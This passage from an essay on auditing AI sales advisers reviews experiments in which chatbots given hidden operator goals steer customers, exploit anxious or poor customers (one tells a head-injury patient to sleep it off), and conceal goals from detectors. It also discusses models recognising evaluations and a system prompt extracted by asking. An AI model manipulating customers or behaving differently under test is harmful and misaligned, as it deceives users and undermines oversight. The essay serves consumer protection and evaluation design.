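Salvi and colleagues also asked participants who had noticed a bias to name the promoted books. With the persuasive chatbot, about 80% of the books they named were sponsored. When participants who noticed nothing were given a score of zero, average accuracy was 17.9%, compared with 35.1% when the books carried labels and 9.5% when the chatbot hid its aim. Most participants failed because they suspected nothing, so few would have thought to ask for the neutral table from Maier and colleagues' flight tests. Software that reads the transcripts may do better, since three language models closely matched human coders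 in identifying the chatbots' tactics.

Steering can influence customers even when they notice it. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 steered people towards one of two products in a hypothetical purchase. About 61% noticed, perhaps because steering is easier to spot when there are only two products. Roughly 36% of participants would have chosen differently if the chatbot had pushed the other product. The effect was weaker among those who noticed but did not disappear.

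### The book or a dollar

After choosing a book, participants in Salvi and colleagues' study could keep it or take $1 instead. Although the books in the catalogue cost $7.40 on average, 61% to 70% of each group took the dollar. The differences between groups were not statistically significant. The researchers conclude that the chatbots genuinely convinced people, since they valued the books they had been talked into at least as much as others valued theirs.

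Taking the dollar was also the closest option in this experiment to buying nothing. The persuasive chatbot strongly affected which book people chose, but had no clear effect on whether they kept a book or took the dollar. The share who kept their book was 4.6 percentage points higher with the chatbot than with the search page, but the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 5 points lower to 14 points higher.

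The researchers then revealed the experiment's purpose and which books were sponsored, and let everyone choose again. With the persuasive chatbot, the share keeping the book fell by 5.2 percentage points, equivalent to about one in seven of those who had kept it the first time. The drop was almost as large among people who had seen the warning and the labels. They already knew which books were sponsored, so they must have learned something else from the explanation, perhaps that the chatbot's arguments were part of the promotion.

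People who used a chatbot also rated the experience higher than people who used the search page, but they were no more confident that the book suited them and no more likely to say they would read it.

Even a high rating for a purchase would not show that the customer needed it. Suppose two homeowners replace their 12-year-old water heaters on a chatbot's advice. One heater would have burst within a month, and the other would have run for four more years. Both owners now have hot water and a dry basement, and both may give the adviser five stars. The owner who did not need a new heater may even be more grateful, if an exaggerated warning convinced her that she had narrowly escaped a flood. To judge whether she needed it, she would have to know how long the old one would have lasted.

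Dissatisfaction is no better a guide to whether a purchase was necessary, because a patient may resent a painful root canal that saved her tooth. A book is easier to judge because the reader can at least find out whether she enjoys it, and the researchers could tell her afterwards which books the chatbot had been promoting. Nobody can tell the homeowner with the same certainty whether her old heater needed replacing.

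### Advisers with a hidden aim

To count bad choices, researchers need to know what the customer requires. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) wrote the requirements themselves. Some of their 233 participants dealt with emotional dilemmas, and the others helped an imaginary shopper choose a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medicine or an online clothes shop. Each shopper had a budget and a list of requirements, and one of four options met them. Of the other three, one looked like a scam, one had more features than she wanted and exceeded her budget, and one was cheap at first but tied her to continuing fees.

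Participants rated the options, discussed them with OpenAI's GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated them again. One version of the model had hidden instructions that awarded it 100 points for steering people to a particular bad option, 50 for either of the other bad ones and none for the best. The results section reports that participants switched to a bad option in 61.4% of cases with this version and 28.3% with a neutral one, while the abstract gives 62.3% and 35.8%. Participants switched to the best option in 5.3% of cases with the steering version and 31.7% with the neutral one.

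A third version, which also had a list of established manipulation tactics, led to no more bad choices than the version with only a hidden aim, but it made people more suspicious. Without being asked, 28.9% of its users mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13.2% of the hidden-aim group. About 87% of the hidden-aim group still called their adviser helpful.

The product with too many features is a clear example of overstated need, like the 80-gallon water heater for someone who lives alone. But the main results combine all three bad options, so they do not show how many people accepted the unnecessary extras. Participants were also spending hypothetical money on behalf of a fictional person. The 28.3% figure for the neutral version is still concerning, because that version was instructed to give unbiased help.

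A much larger study also found that adding manipulative tactics often made little difference. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. They work at Google and Google DeepMind and tested their company's Gemini 3 Pro. About a third of participants read cards that argued for one side of a question. Another third talked to the model, which had a hidden goal of persuading them to take one side. The rest talked to the model when it had the same kind of hidden goal and was also told to use manipulative tactics, such as false urgency and appeals to fear or guilt.

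The researchers counted these tactics only in the conversations about public policy. They appeared in 30.3% of replies when the model was told to use them and in 8.8% when it was given only the goal. Both versions changed more minds than the cards did, but the more manipulative one had no significant advantage over the other. In experiments on investing, the more manipulative version strengthened more people's existing preferences, but it did not reverse more of them or persuade more people to stake a bonus payment. In those on food supplements, it reversed more preferences. How often a model manipulates is therefore a poor guide to how well it succeeds. An operator that searches its chatbot's replies for alarming phrases could wrongly conclude that the chatbot is harmless because it uses few of them.

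In the policy conversations, people were less likely to move towards the model's position when it had appealed to fear or guilt. These appeals may have put people off, or the model may have used them mainly on people who were already resisting. The result also may not apply to purchases, because a warning about farm subsidies is less personal than a warning about one's own teeth.

The experiments on money and health also tested whether people would pay. Both versions of the model led more people to stake their bonus on an investment than the cards did. Neither version significantly changed how many people gave up part of their bonus for a trial of a supplement. The cards in the health experiments were unusually persuasive, which may have hidden some of the model's influence. Still, as with the books, the more manipulative model changed which product people preferred without clearly making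 more of them pay for it.

### A sales chatbot on 100 websites

Participants in these experiments were paid, while visitors to a shopping website may be about to spend their own money. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports a field experiment on such visitors. Its results should be treated with more caution than the study's size suggests, because Tannenbaum runs the company that sells the chatbot, Javo, and does not claim that the study was registered or that its statistics were independently reviewed.

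The experiment covered 60 online shops selling goods such as furniture, clothes and cosmetics. It also covered 25 travel businesses and 15 service businesses, including four home-services firms and three financial advisers. On the financial advisers' sites, the chatbot could book consultations but not recommend investments. Javo is an open-weight model that the company trained further on 4.6 million commercial conversations. Part of this training rewarded replies like those that had come before a booking, a sales lead or a stated intention to buy.

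Between May and September 2026, software randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors to groups by an identifier in their browsers, and returning visitors stayed in the same group. Most sites had three groups: no chatbot, Javo, and GPT-5.2 with the same chat window and product information. Twenty sites also had a group that could chat with human staff.

On the 85 sites that took orders or bookings, revenue per visitor was 10.0% higher with Javo than without a chatbot (95% confidence interval 5.1% to 14.9%). This average includes the 92% of visitors who never wrote to it. Across all 100 sites, the share of visitors who bought something or became a sales lead rose by 8.0%. The study's planning assumed that 22 in every 1,000 visitors would do so anyway, and at that rate Javo added about two more. Among visitors who used the chat, Javo did about as well as human staff, at 1.8% of the cost per conversation.

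Some of the figures are hard to reconcile. Revenue per visitor was 16.9% higher with Javo than with GPT-5.2, which implies that the sites earned roughly 6% less per visitor with GPT-5.2 than with no chatbot. Tannenbaum does not discuss this. The general claim that a chatbot can raise sales is better supported. An earlier field experiment by Fang and colleagues, which the paper cites, found a 16.3% increase in sales on a large retail platform, with no increase in returns.

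The study did measure some possible signs of harm. Customers returned 4.0% of orders with Javo and 4.1% without a chatbot, and cancelled 11.9% of bookings with Javo and 12.2% without. Complaints were slightly rarer with Javo, and visitors rated their chats with it about as highly as chats with human staff. But customers were not asked whether they regretted a purchase, and nobody checked whether it suited them. Return rates can miss customers who wrongly believe they need a product, because they have no reason to send it back.

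Human auditors read 5,000 of the conversations and looked for false statements about products, invented discounts, false urgency and pressure after a refusal. Their checklist did not cover telling a customer that she needed something she could do without, or failing to mention something she did need. On the home-services sites, success meant a lead that the firm accepted as worth pursuing, whether or not the customer turned out to need a repair.

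### What disclosure does

In Salvi and colleagues' experiment, the warning and the "Sponsored" labels reduced the share of people who took a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. They may still help, since the true reduction could be as large as 15 points, or more than two-fifths of the persuasive chatbot's lead over the neutral one. The researchers also recruited the group with labels about two weeks after the group without them, so the comparison is imperfect.

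Fuller disclosure more clearly reduced political persuasion. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Support rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale with no disclosure, and by 13.1 with a prominent label saying the content was AI-generated. It rose by only 6.3 points when participants also read the chatbot's instructions, including the order to hide its goal.

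Nearly everyone in that experiment knew they were talking to an AI even without the label, so it added no new information. Disclosure can matter a great deal when people don't already know. Tannenbaum cites a 2019 field experiment on loan renewals by Luo and colleagues, in which purchases fell by more than 79.7% when customers were told at the start that they were dealing with a chatbot. By analogy, a clinic's customer might learn more from "this chatbot's instructions are to book consultations" than from "you are talking to an AI". Nobody seems to have tested such a notice on people considering treatment.

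A warning can also change what people think of an adviser without changing how much it influences them. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,610 people discussed a personal dilemma with a flattering chatbot. Labels that mentioned the flattery slightly reduced trust in the chatbot but did not change its influence.

Research on human advisers found more serious problems with disclosure. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) showed that people do not discount biased advice enough, even when they know about the adviser's conflict of interest. Disclosure can also lead the adviser to exaggerate more. Suppose a repair is worth $1,000 to a customer, and an adviser on commission says it is worth $1,200. After disclosing the commission, the adviser says $1,400, and the customer takes off $100.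 She now values the repair at $1,300, which leaves her worse off than if she had accepted the original $1,200.

Advisers who disclose a commission may exaggerate because they expect people to give their advice less weight, or because they feel that disclosing it entitles them to push harder. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) tested both explanations. When Sunita Sah repeated part of this work in 2019, advisers again gave more biased advice after disclosure, but disclosure had little or no effect on the people receiving the advice.

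Disclosure can also make bad advice harder to refuse. In six experiments reported in *The burden of disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) found that people could trust an adviser less after a disclosure but feel more pressure to comply, because they felt obliged to help the adviser. Their paper *Insinuation Anxiety* describes a related worry that turning down the advice will look like an accusation of dishonesty. A customer may feel less of this pressure with a chatbot, which she cannot offend, but it could return when she meets the clinic's staff.

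Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that disclosure reduced bias when advisers thought their profession put clients first, and increased bias when they thought it put advisers' own interests first. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy studied advisers who told clients what jars of coins were worth and had reputations to protect. They concluded that competition for clients may make compulsory disclosure unnecessary. But clients can check a jar's value by counting the coins, and they have no such check for credence goods.

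Cain and Banker (2020) argued in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that disclosure works best in laboratory experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying. A clinic's customer usually learns only that the adviser has a reason to exaggerate, not whether or by how much it has exaggerated.

How much of this applies to AI is uncertain. Salvi and colleagues' chatbots did not push harder when the books carried labels, so they showed no sign of the exaggeration that Cain and colleagues found in people. However, they sometimes presented sponsorship as a mark of quality. An operator could also respond to a disclosure rule by rewriting the system prompt to make the chatbot more persuasive.

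Disclosure can harm customers when the advice is good, because they may distrust a correct warning and ignore a real need. Sah and Feiler (2020), in *The Disclosure Penalty and the Altruistic Signal*, examine how disclosure affects the relationship between adviser and client in such cases. Sah (2023), in *The paradox of disclosure*, argues for resolving conflicts of interest instead of only disclosing them. A clinic could do this by removing the sales goal from its chatbot's system prompt.

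### From e-books to costly services

An adviser might have more influence over costly services than over books because customers know less about the services. Salvi and colleagues recruited people who read e-books every week and knew what they liked, but few homeowners know what a failing tank looks like, and few patients can read an X-ray. Customers may also fear losing far more by ignoring a warning about their roof or teeth than by choosing a bad book. Fear does not always persuade, as the policy conversations showed, but it may work better on people who cannot judge the danger themselves.

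The experiment also promoted books at random, whereas a business can match its sales pitch to the customer. Customers who are most worried about their health or their house may be the easiest to convince, like the high-risk customers in the laboratory market described earlier.

A high price, however, should make steering less effective. The participants paid nothing for their books and had to choose one, while someone considering a $10,000 operation can decline and keep her money. Among real shoppers, Javo raised the share who bought or became a lead by 8%, far less than the near-tripling in sponsored book choices. The two figures measure different things, and most of the shoppers never used the chat, but the gap is a reason not to expect a chatbot to triple the number of operations.

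Expensive purchases also tend to take longer, which gives customers time to ask someone else, as Joanna Stern did about the deep cleaning. This protects only customers who have doubts, and most people in the book experiment had none. The protection is also weaker when there is a deadline, as when an insurer demands a new roof, or when everyone the customer asks would profit from the sale.

A smaller effect could do more harm. If a chatbot moves 34 in 100 readers to a different book, most of them lose little, because they still get a book. If it persuades two in 100 people to have an unnecessary $10,000 operation, they lose $20,000 between them and face the risks of surgery. False reassurance can be just as harmful, but none of the shopping experiments tested an adviser that talks people out of something they need.

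## How can one test whether an AI adviser overstates need?

To tell whether an adviser overstates need, a tester has to know what the customer needs. To hold the operator responsible, the tester must also know what the same adviser would have said without a commercial aim. No published test seems to establish both, but *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It measured how 15 language models changed their advice when the system prompt contained an operator goal, a commercial aim that the customer cannot see.

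### Turning a model against its own advice

Jiang and colleagues wrote 540 everyday decisions, 45 in each of 12 areas such as health, insurance and housing. Each decision involves a fictional company, a customer and two options. In one, an airline customer can take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund.

Each model first faced every decision 20 times without a goal. A combination of model and decision stayed in the test only if at least 12 of the 20 answers clearly chose an option and at least 80% of those answers chose the same one. About 96% of combinations passed. In the airline example, all 20 answers recommended the refund.

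They then made the voucher the operator's goal by adding a sentence to the system prompt that began "Your objective in this conversation is to get the customer to". Because the model had consistently preferred the refund, a jump in replies favouring the voucher could be attributed to that sentence. Other versions of the prompt also told the model to hide the goal and write like a neutral adviser, said that management and the legal team had approved the goal, or promised the model 100 points for success.

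Each customer also disclosed something about her situation. Some customers said money was extremely tight, while matched controls sent the same message but said money was not an issue. Other pairs contrasted anxiety with calm, ignorance with knowledge, and having nobody to ask with having family and friends. Two language models labelled 619,600 replies, recording whether each reply pushed the operator's goal and whether it exploited the customer's situation by using it as a reason to accept. One reply recommended the voucher with the words "Considering how tight things are right now".

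A goal might make a model pushier with everyone, so Jiang and colleagues measured the extra exploitation of vulnerable customers with a difference-in-differences:

τ = (V₁ − V₀) − (C₁ − C₀)

V is the share of replies to vulnerable customers that exploit their situation, and C is the same share for the controls. The subscript 1 means with the goal and 0 means without it. Suppose the goal raises the share from 3% to 20% among customers short of money and from 2% to 9% among the controls. Then τ is 17 − 7, or 10 percentage points.

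### What the goal changed

Fourteen of the 15 models pushed the goal. The table shows how often some of them did so under four of the system prompts.

| Model | No goal | Goal | Goal, with orders to hide it | Goal, with 100 points for success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine open-weight models | 13.9% | 54.1% | 26.2% | 69.3% |
| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 7.9% | 88.0% | 49.4% | 82.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12.2% | 66.9% | 28.2% | 80.0% |
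| GPT-5.4-mini | 2.0% | 31.3% | 10.0% | 41.1% |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 1.4% | 2.1% | 1.4% | 1.8% |

The exception, GPT-6.1-sol, almost never complied, whatever promises the prompt contained. A developer can therefore build a model that refuses to sell against its own judgement. The test doesn't show how OpenAI achieved this, or whether the model would also resist a goal it found more reasonable.

Twelve of the 15 models exploited customers' distress or money worries. In the open-weight models, the goal raised exploitation by 6.7 points more for anxious customers than for calm ones (95% interval 5.2 to 8.2), and by 10.4 points more for customers short of money than for those who weren't (8.3 to 12.4). Whether customers had anyone to ask made no difference. Customers who said they knew little were exploited slightly less than those who said they knew a lot. This is only mildly reassuring, since an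 adviser may not need to pressure someone who can't judge its claims.

When the goal was a more expensive or faster option, which resembles overstated need, anxiety raised exploitation by 14.5 points and money worries raised it by 5.7. When the goal was to skip a protective step, which resembles missed need, anxiety raised it by 1.7 points and money worries by 12.7. Anxious customers may therefore be more exposed to upselling, and poor customers to advice that they can do without something they need. In one example of such advice, Gemini-3.6-Flash told an anxious customer who had hit her head to sleep it off at home instead of going to the emergency room.

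The same model had hidden instructions to sell a $3,000 laser package to a customer short of money. Its reply read like a balanced cost comparison but ended by offering instalments to "lock in the lower package rate today". By contrast, GPT-5.4-mini exploited money worries less often when given a sales goal than the controls would predict (τ = −6.7). It advised one customer short of money against paying $120 for the seat selection it was supposed to sell.

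### Detecting exploitation from the conversation

A consumer organisation reading complaints would see only the conversation, so Jiang and colleagues trained detectors to identify exploitation from the text. They tested the detectors on replies that all pushed an option, half of which were exploitative. The best detectors classified about 79% of replies correctly from the reply alone and 83% when they also had the customer's message, compared with 50% for guessing. When the researchers asked ready-made language models directly, the models averaged at most 62%.

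Exploitative pushes would be a minority in ordinary use, since they made up 9.1% of the open-weight models' replies when the models had no goal or an openly stated one. On these replies, one of the better detectors caught 67% of the exploitative pushes, and 65% of the replies it flagged were exploitative. Among 1,000 such replies, it would flag about 93, 61 of them correctly, and miss 30 exploitative pushes. It would be useful for choosing which conversations a person should read, but it is too unreliable to prove wrongdoing.

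Detectors also did worse on replies to the customers who most need protection. On the open-weight models' replies, one detector missed 29% of exploitative pushes aimed at customers short of money, but only 10% of those aimed at other customers. Jiang and colleagues suggest that sympathetic and manipulative sentences share most of their words. Detectors also performed markedly worse on a kind of vulnerability that was absent from their training.

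Showing that the operator is to blame for a push is harder, because models sometimes push an option without being given a goal. One study measured how often a detector ranked a push that came from a goal above one that didn't, where guessing would score 50%. The detector scored 94.9% on open-weight models with an openly stated goal. When the prompt told the model to hide the goal, the score fell to 61.2%, and to 53.3% for commercial models the detector had not been trained on. Two people who tried the task on 50 pushes from the hidden-goal set were right 56% and 66% of the time.

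Training the detector on several styles of prompt, including ones with hidden goals, raised its score from 53.3% to 84.3%. But an operator can hide a goal in a way the auditor hasn't anticipated. Telling the model to give "only plain facts" lowered the score of a detector trained on openly stated goals to 48.0%.

### Where the customer's need drops out

Jiang and colleagues compare the advice a model gives under an operator's goal with its own neutral advice, so their test shows whether the goal changes the advice but not whether either version is right. This matters for models like ERNIE Bot, which recommended unnecessary tests without prompting from a seller. If a model's neutral advice is to buy a useless scan, the method makes "skip the scan" the operator's goal and counts good advice as a push. The researchers also never tested a goal that agreed with the model's own recommendation,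 which may be the usual situation for a business whose adviser already tends to recommend treatment.

Every decision had exactly two options, and every test ended after one reply. A real customer might ask about a water heater, hear that it could fail, and only then learn of a special offer. *CogManip* (2026), a test of manipulation over several turns, found that goals in the system prompt changed the mix of tactics that DeepSeek-V3.2 used, and that some goals may replace overt manipulation with subtler emotional control.

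### A direct test of need

A direct test starts with cases that experts have already judged. For a plumbing company's adviser, each case could give the age of a water heater, the colour of its water and photographs of the floor. Several plumbers who will earn nothing from the job independently decide whether the heater needs replacing, by when, and whether waiting would be reasonable.

*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method for medical advice. Three doctors judged each case, and the majority decided whether the patient could manage at home, should see someone in person, or needed a test, referral or other resource. The researchers scored unnecessary and missing care separately. Most of the five models they tested recommended unnecessary care more often than doctors did. The experiment didn't involve selling anything, so a direct test would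 have to add a seller's goal.

Test cases should come in pairs that differ only in the evidence. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 44 open-weight models this way in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, asking whether it would be wise to use a humidifier in a very dry room and then in a dangerously wet one. A homeowner could ask about the same 12-year-old water heater twice, once with a dry floor and once with a damp patch under the tank. An adviser that says "replace it" both times is not using the evidence.

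Dong and colleagues also found that models approved of tools that slightly overshot, leaving the room no better than before, about as often as they approved of tools that helped. A good set of test cases would therefore include harmless but useless purchases, which are common among elective services.

The tester gives each case to two versions of the adviser. Both use the same model, settings and company documents, but one version's system prompt also tells it to pursue sales, for example "try to book a replacement". Each case should be run several times in each version because replies vary. The difference between the two versions' replies measures the effect of the sales instruction. A third version could be told to discourage claims, as a home-warranty company might want, to test how easily an operator can make the adviser miss real needs.

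| Measure | Cases that count | What counts as an error |
|---|---|---|
| False claim of need | Experts say no work is needed | The reply says or implies that it is |
| Missed need | Experts say work is needed | The reply does not say so |
| Omitted do-nothing option | Experts say waiting is reasonable | The reply does not mention declining, waiting or monitoring |
| False urgency | Experts have agreed on a safe date, or on no deadline | The reply sets an earlier deadline |

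Testers should decide how to score borderline wordings before they see any replies. They should also record the strongest verb in each reply, because a yes-or-no score would not show that an adviser moves from "could" to "should" in every conversation.

Testers also need a rule for scoring replies that refer the customer to a professional. *IatroBench* (2026), which scores the harm done by leaving out medical advice, includes a question about coming off benzodiazepines, a class of sedative. Some models referred the patient to a doctor instead of giving a schedule for reducing the dose. A plumbing adviser that answers every question with "book an inspection" could be scored as making no false claims and missing no needs, while selling everyone an inspection. Testers can score such replies separately and count how many lead to the operator's own paid service.

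The customer's behaviour affects the result too. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), simulated patients pressed models for emergency care they didn't need, and the models gave in to 44.0% of requests for CT scans. An adviser that gives in to a determined customer has a different fault from one that talks a doubtful customer into buying, so the test should include both kinds of customer and report their results separately. The customer's tone also matters. Gourabathina and colleagues rewrote cases to change the patient's gender or tone. In cases where the doctors' majority verdict stayed the same, GPT-4o lost 3.6 points of accuracy and Qwen2.5-32B lost 13.0, while the doctors' own accuracy hardly changed.

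### An invented example

Suppose the plumbers label 200 heaters as needing replacement and 200 as not needing it. The results below are invented and include one reply per case in each version.

| | Without the seller's goal | With the seller's goal |
|---|---|---|
| False claims of need, out of 200 | 12 (6%) | 50 (25%) |
| Correct claims of need, out of 200 | 180 (90%) | 190 (95%) |
| Missed needs, out of 200 | 20 (10%) | 10 (5%) |

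The goal raises false claims by 19 percentage points. To work out how far chance could have affected this figure, a tester can calculate its standard error:

√(0.06 × 0.94 ÷ 200 + 0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.035

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a margin of about 7 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 12 to 26 points. This calculation treats the two sets of replies as independent. Since both versions advised on the same heaters, a paired calculation would usually give a somewhat narrower interval.

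The operator could reply that its adviser now misses half as many real needs. That improvement is less certain, because the interval for the rise in correct claims runs from about 0 to 10 points. Even if it is real, whether customers gain depends on how many of them need work. If 100 of 1,000 customers need a new heater, the adviser without the goal correctly tells 90 customers that they need one and wrongly tells 54 others the same. With the goal, it correctly tells 95 and wrongly tells 225, so the share of its warnings that are right falls from 63% to 30%.

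The adviser makes 34 additional false claims for each additional real need it reports. That ratio could be acceptable if it is recommending a free gas leak check, but it is too high for a heater that costs thousands, unless a missed failure costs the customer more than 34 times as much as an unnecessary replacement.

### Readier to say "needed", or worse at telling?

An adviser might make more false claims because it now requires less evidence before it says "needed", or because it has become worse at telling good heaters from bad ones. Signal detection theory separates these two causes. It treats the adviser as if it scored each case on how strongly the evidence points to a need, and said "needed" whenever the score passed a threshold.

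Its two measures use H, the share of real needs the adviser reports, and F, the share of other cases in which it wrongly claims a need:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. Sensitivity, d′, measures how far apart the adviser's scores are for the two kinds of case, so a higher d′ means the adviser tells them apart better. The criterion, c, measures where the adviser's threshold for saying "needed" lies. When c is zero, the adviser makes false claims of need and misses real needs at equal rates. A positive c means it leans against saying "needed", and a negative c means it leans towards saying it.

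Without the goal, z(0.90) is 1.282 and z(0.06) is −1.555, so d′ is 2.84 and c is 0.14. With the goal, z(0.95) is 1.645 and z(0.25) is −0.674, so d′ is 2.32 and c is −0.49. The adviser went from a slight bias against reporting a need to a clear bias toward it, and became worse at telling the heaters apart.

The drop in d′ undermines the operator's defence. If the adviser had kept its original sensitivity and only lowered its threshold, it could have reported 95% of real needs while making false claims in about 12% of the other cases, but it made them in 25%. So about 6 points of the 19-point rise in false claims were needed to find more real needs, and the other 13 brought customers no benefit. With 200 cases of each kind, however, the drop in d′ is only just distinguishable from chance (95% interval about 0 to 1.0), while the shift in the criterion is clear. A tester who wanted to rely on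 the drop would need more cases.

Overall accuracy would have hidden much of this, because it falls only from 92% to 85% in the example, and two advisers with the same accuracy can err in opposite directions. Dong and colleagues give a real case from a test of when a model should call a software tool. Gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini scored almost the same, at 0.65 and 0.64, but Gemma seldom used the tool even when it should have, while Phi used it on most examples.

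A real study found a pattern similar to the invented one. *FearCaut-Qwen* (Zhou, 2026) studied a model that judges from photographs whether buildings are unsafe after an earthquake. The model flagged only 27.0% of unsafe buildings but raised no false alarms. After Zhou altered its internal activity in a direction associated with fear, it flagged 75.7% of unsafe buildings, but the published figures imply that it also flagged 10 of the 28 that were not unsafe. Its criterion fell by 1.5 and its d′ by 0.49. The study involved no seller, but a salesperson who frightens customers into action might hope for a similar shift in them.

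Neither formula works if an adviser never errs, because z of 0% or 100% is infinite. Zhou therefore added half a case to each count and one case to each total. The theory also assumes that the scores for both kinds of case follow bell curves of equal width. If they don't, d′ can change when only the threshold has moved. Recording "could", "should" and "need to" separately also lets testers check this assumption, because each verb marks a different threshold and d′ should be similar at all of them if the assumption holds.

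The right threshold for raising the alarm varies by service. An adviser should raise it on weaker evidence for a gas leak than for wrinkles. But the seller's goal isn't evidence about the condition of the customer's heater or how much a leak would harm her, so it can't justify moving the threshold.

### When the experts disagree

The doctors in Gourabathina and colleagues' study matched the majority verdict 90.5% of the time on average, and GPT-4o matched it 91.7% of the time. A few errors against such a standard shouldn't count heavily against an AI adviser, since experts don't fully meet it either.

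Suppose the plumbers are wrong about 10 of the 200 heaters they passed as sound. A perfect adviser would then appear to make false claims in 5% of those cases. The difference between the two versions is much less sensitive to such mistakes, because the tester scores both against the same labels. In the invented example, it would shrink from 19 points to about 18. A tester can therefore be more confident in concluding that a goal made an adviser worse than in estimating the adviser's error rate.

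Cases on which experts disagree are worth keeping as a separate group. If two of four plumbers would wait another year, the adviser does best to say that plumbers would disagree and to explain what the decision depends on. "You need to replace it" would overstate the need, even though two of the plumbers would replace it now, and "it's fine" would understate the need.

### Checking the AI judge

Thousands of replies are too many for people to read, so testers usually ask a language model to label them. This can go badly wrong. Faults in Maier and colleagues' scoring at first made sponsored recommendations seem almost absent. Jiang and colleagues had two people label 300 replies by hand. When the two people agreed with each other and the two AI judges did too, the people's labels matched the judges' 96% of the time. But over all replies, the two judges agreed much less about exploitation than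 about whether a reply pushed the goal at all.

A judge with known error rates can still give a usable result. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of replies that claim a need that the judge correctly marks, and specificity is the share of other replies that it correctly leaves unmarked. If these are 90% and 95%, the judge in the invented example would report false claims in about 10% of cases without the goal and 26% with it, a rise of 16 points. The correction restores the true rates of 6% and 25%.

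People have to label a sample of replies to estimate the judge's error rates, and uncertainty about those rates adds to the uncertainty in the result. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, it took about 200 human labels to bring the 95% interval below 10 points, however many replies the judge had scored.

The sample must also cover both versions of the adviser. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, used a judge to compare two models' answers to biology questions, and the judge marked one model much more accurately than the other. Applying the same correction to both models produced a confident result in the wrong direction. Giving an adviser a seller's goal could easily cause the same problem, because sales talk often implies a need without stating it. If the judge recognized only 70% of the claims in the selling version, a shared correction would put that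 version's rate of false claims at 19% instead of 25%, making the operator look better than it should.

### Advisers that recognize a test

A model that recognizes a test might be more honest during it than with customers. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that the internal activity of all six models it studied differed between test prompts and ordinary ones. It is less clear whether this changes what the models say. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. It also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of one model because the model appeared to recognize the tests.

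If both versions of the adviser become more careful when they detect a test, the test will underestimate the false claims each makes, and probably the difference between them. The problem is worse if only one prompt looks artificial. An instruction that awards 100 points per sale may reveal the test, while "help customers book a visit" looks like an ordinary company prompt.

*Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) reports that small models rely mainly on a prompt's format to spot a test, while larger ones reason more about the situation. Removing multiple-choice questions may therefore be enough to disguise a test from a small model, but a larger one could still detect it if a homeowner's description of a tank is unrealistically neat. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) describes a way around this, in which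 an auditing model takes over an existing conversation and writes the next message as the same user, copying that person's style. An operator with records of past chats could test its own adviser this way. For example, the auditing model could continue a chat in which a customer had asked about opening hours by writing a question from her about her heater.

### Testing the advisers that customers use

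Outsiders normally can't switch a live adviser's sales goal on and off, because they don't control its system prompt, but they can build a copy of the adviser. Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025), in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, got what looked like the system prompt of Khan Academy's tutoring chatbot by asking the chatbot for it. They warn that a copy means little unless the auditor knows both the prompt and the underlying model, and that even then, auditors should compare some of the copy's replies with the original's.

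Testing the model without its chatbot interface can also mislead. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through their public chat pages and through the API, the direct connection that programmers use. Accuracy was 3.4 points higher on average through the API, and adding system prompts that had circulated online did not reliably close the gap. The questions were not about purchases, so it is unknown whether the gap would be larger or smaller for claims of need.

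The surest way to learn what an AI adviser tells customers is to message the live system as a customer. Harvey and colleagues tested Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, by entering 720 prompts by hand from a new account and clearing the chat history each time. They asked each question once because Rufus gave consistent answers. Other chatbots are less consistent, and *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of product recommendations, notes that repeating a request can produce different products. Wang and colleagues sent every question five times, using a fresh browser with no saved history. They submitted each question to all the systems within seconds so that an update could not explain the differences.

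Testers have posed as customers to expose human sellers who overstate need, and this method is cheaper and more exact with AI advisers. A tester can send the same photographs and the same words to 50 clinics in an afternoon. If one clinic's chatbot tells a customer in 40% of conversations that her normal skin needs treatment, and most others do so in 10%, her skin can't explain the gap. The clinic may have a sales goal in its prompt or may just be using a poor model, but its customers receive worse advice in either case.

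Comparing operators can't reveal a fault that they all share. If every clinic's chatbot calls ordinary lines a defect, none will stand out, so testers still need independent experts to label the cases. Testers could also add advisers with nothing to sell to the comparison. To look for a commercial motive, they can adapt the insurance test from the computer repair shops. A customer could mention in half the conversations that her home insurer will cover a new heater. If the chatbot says more often in those conversations that she needs one, the condition of the tank can't explain the increase.

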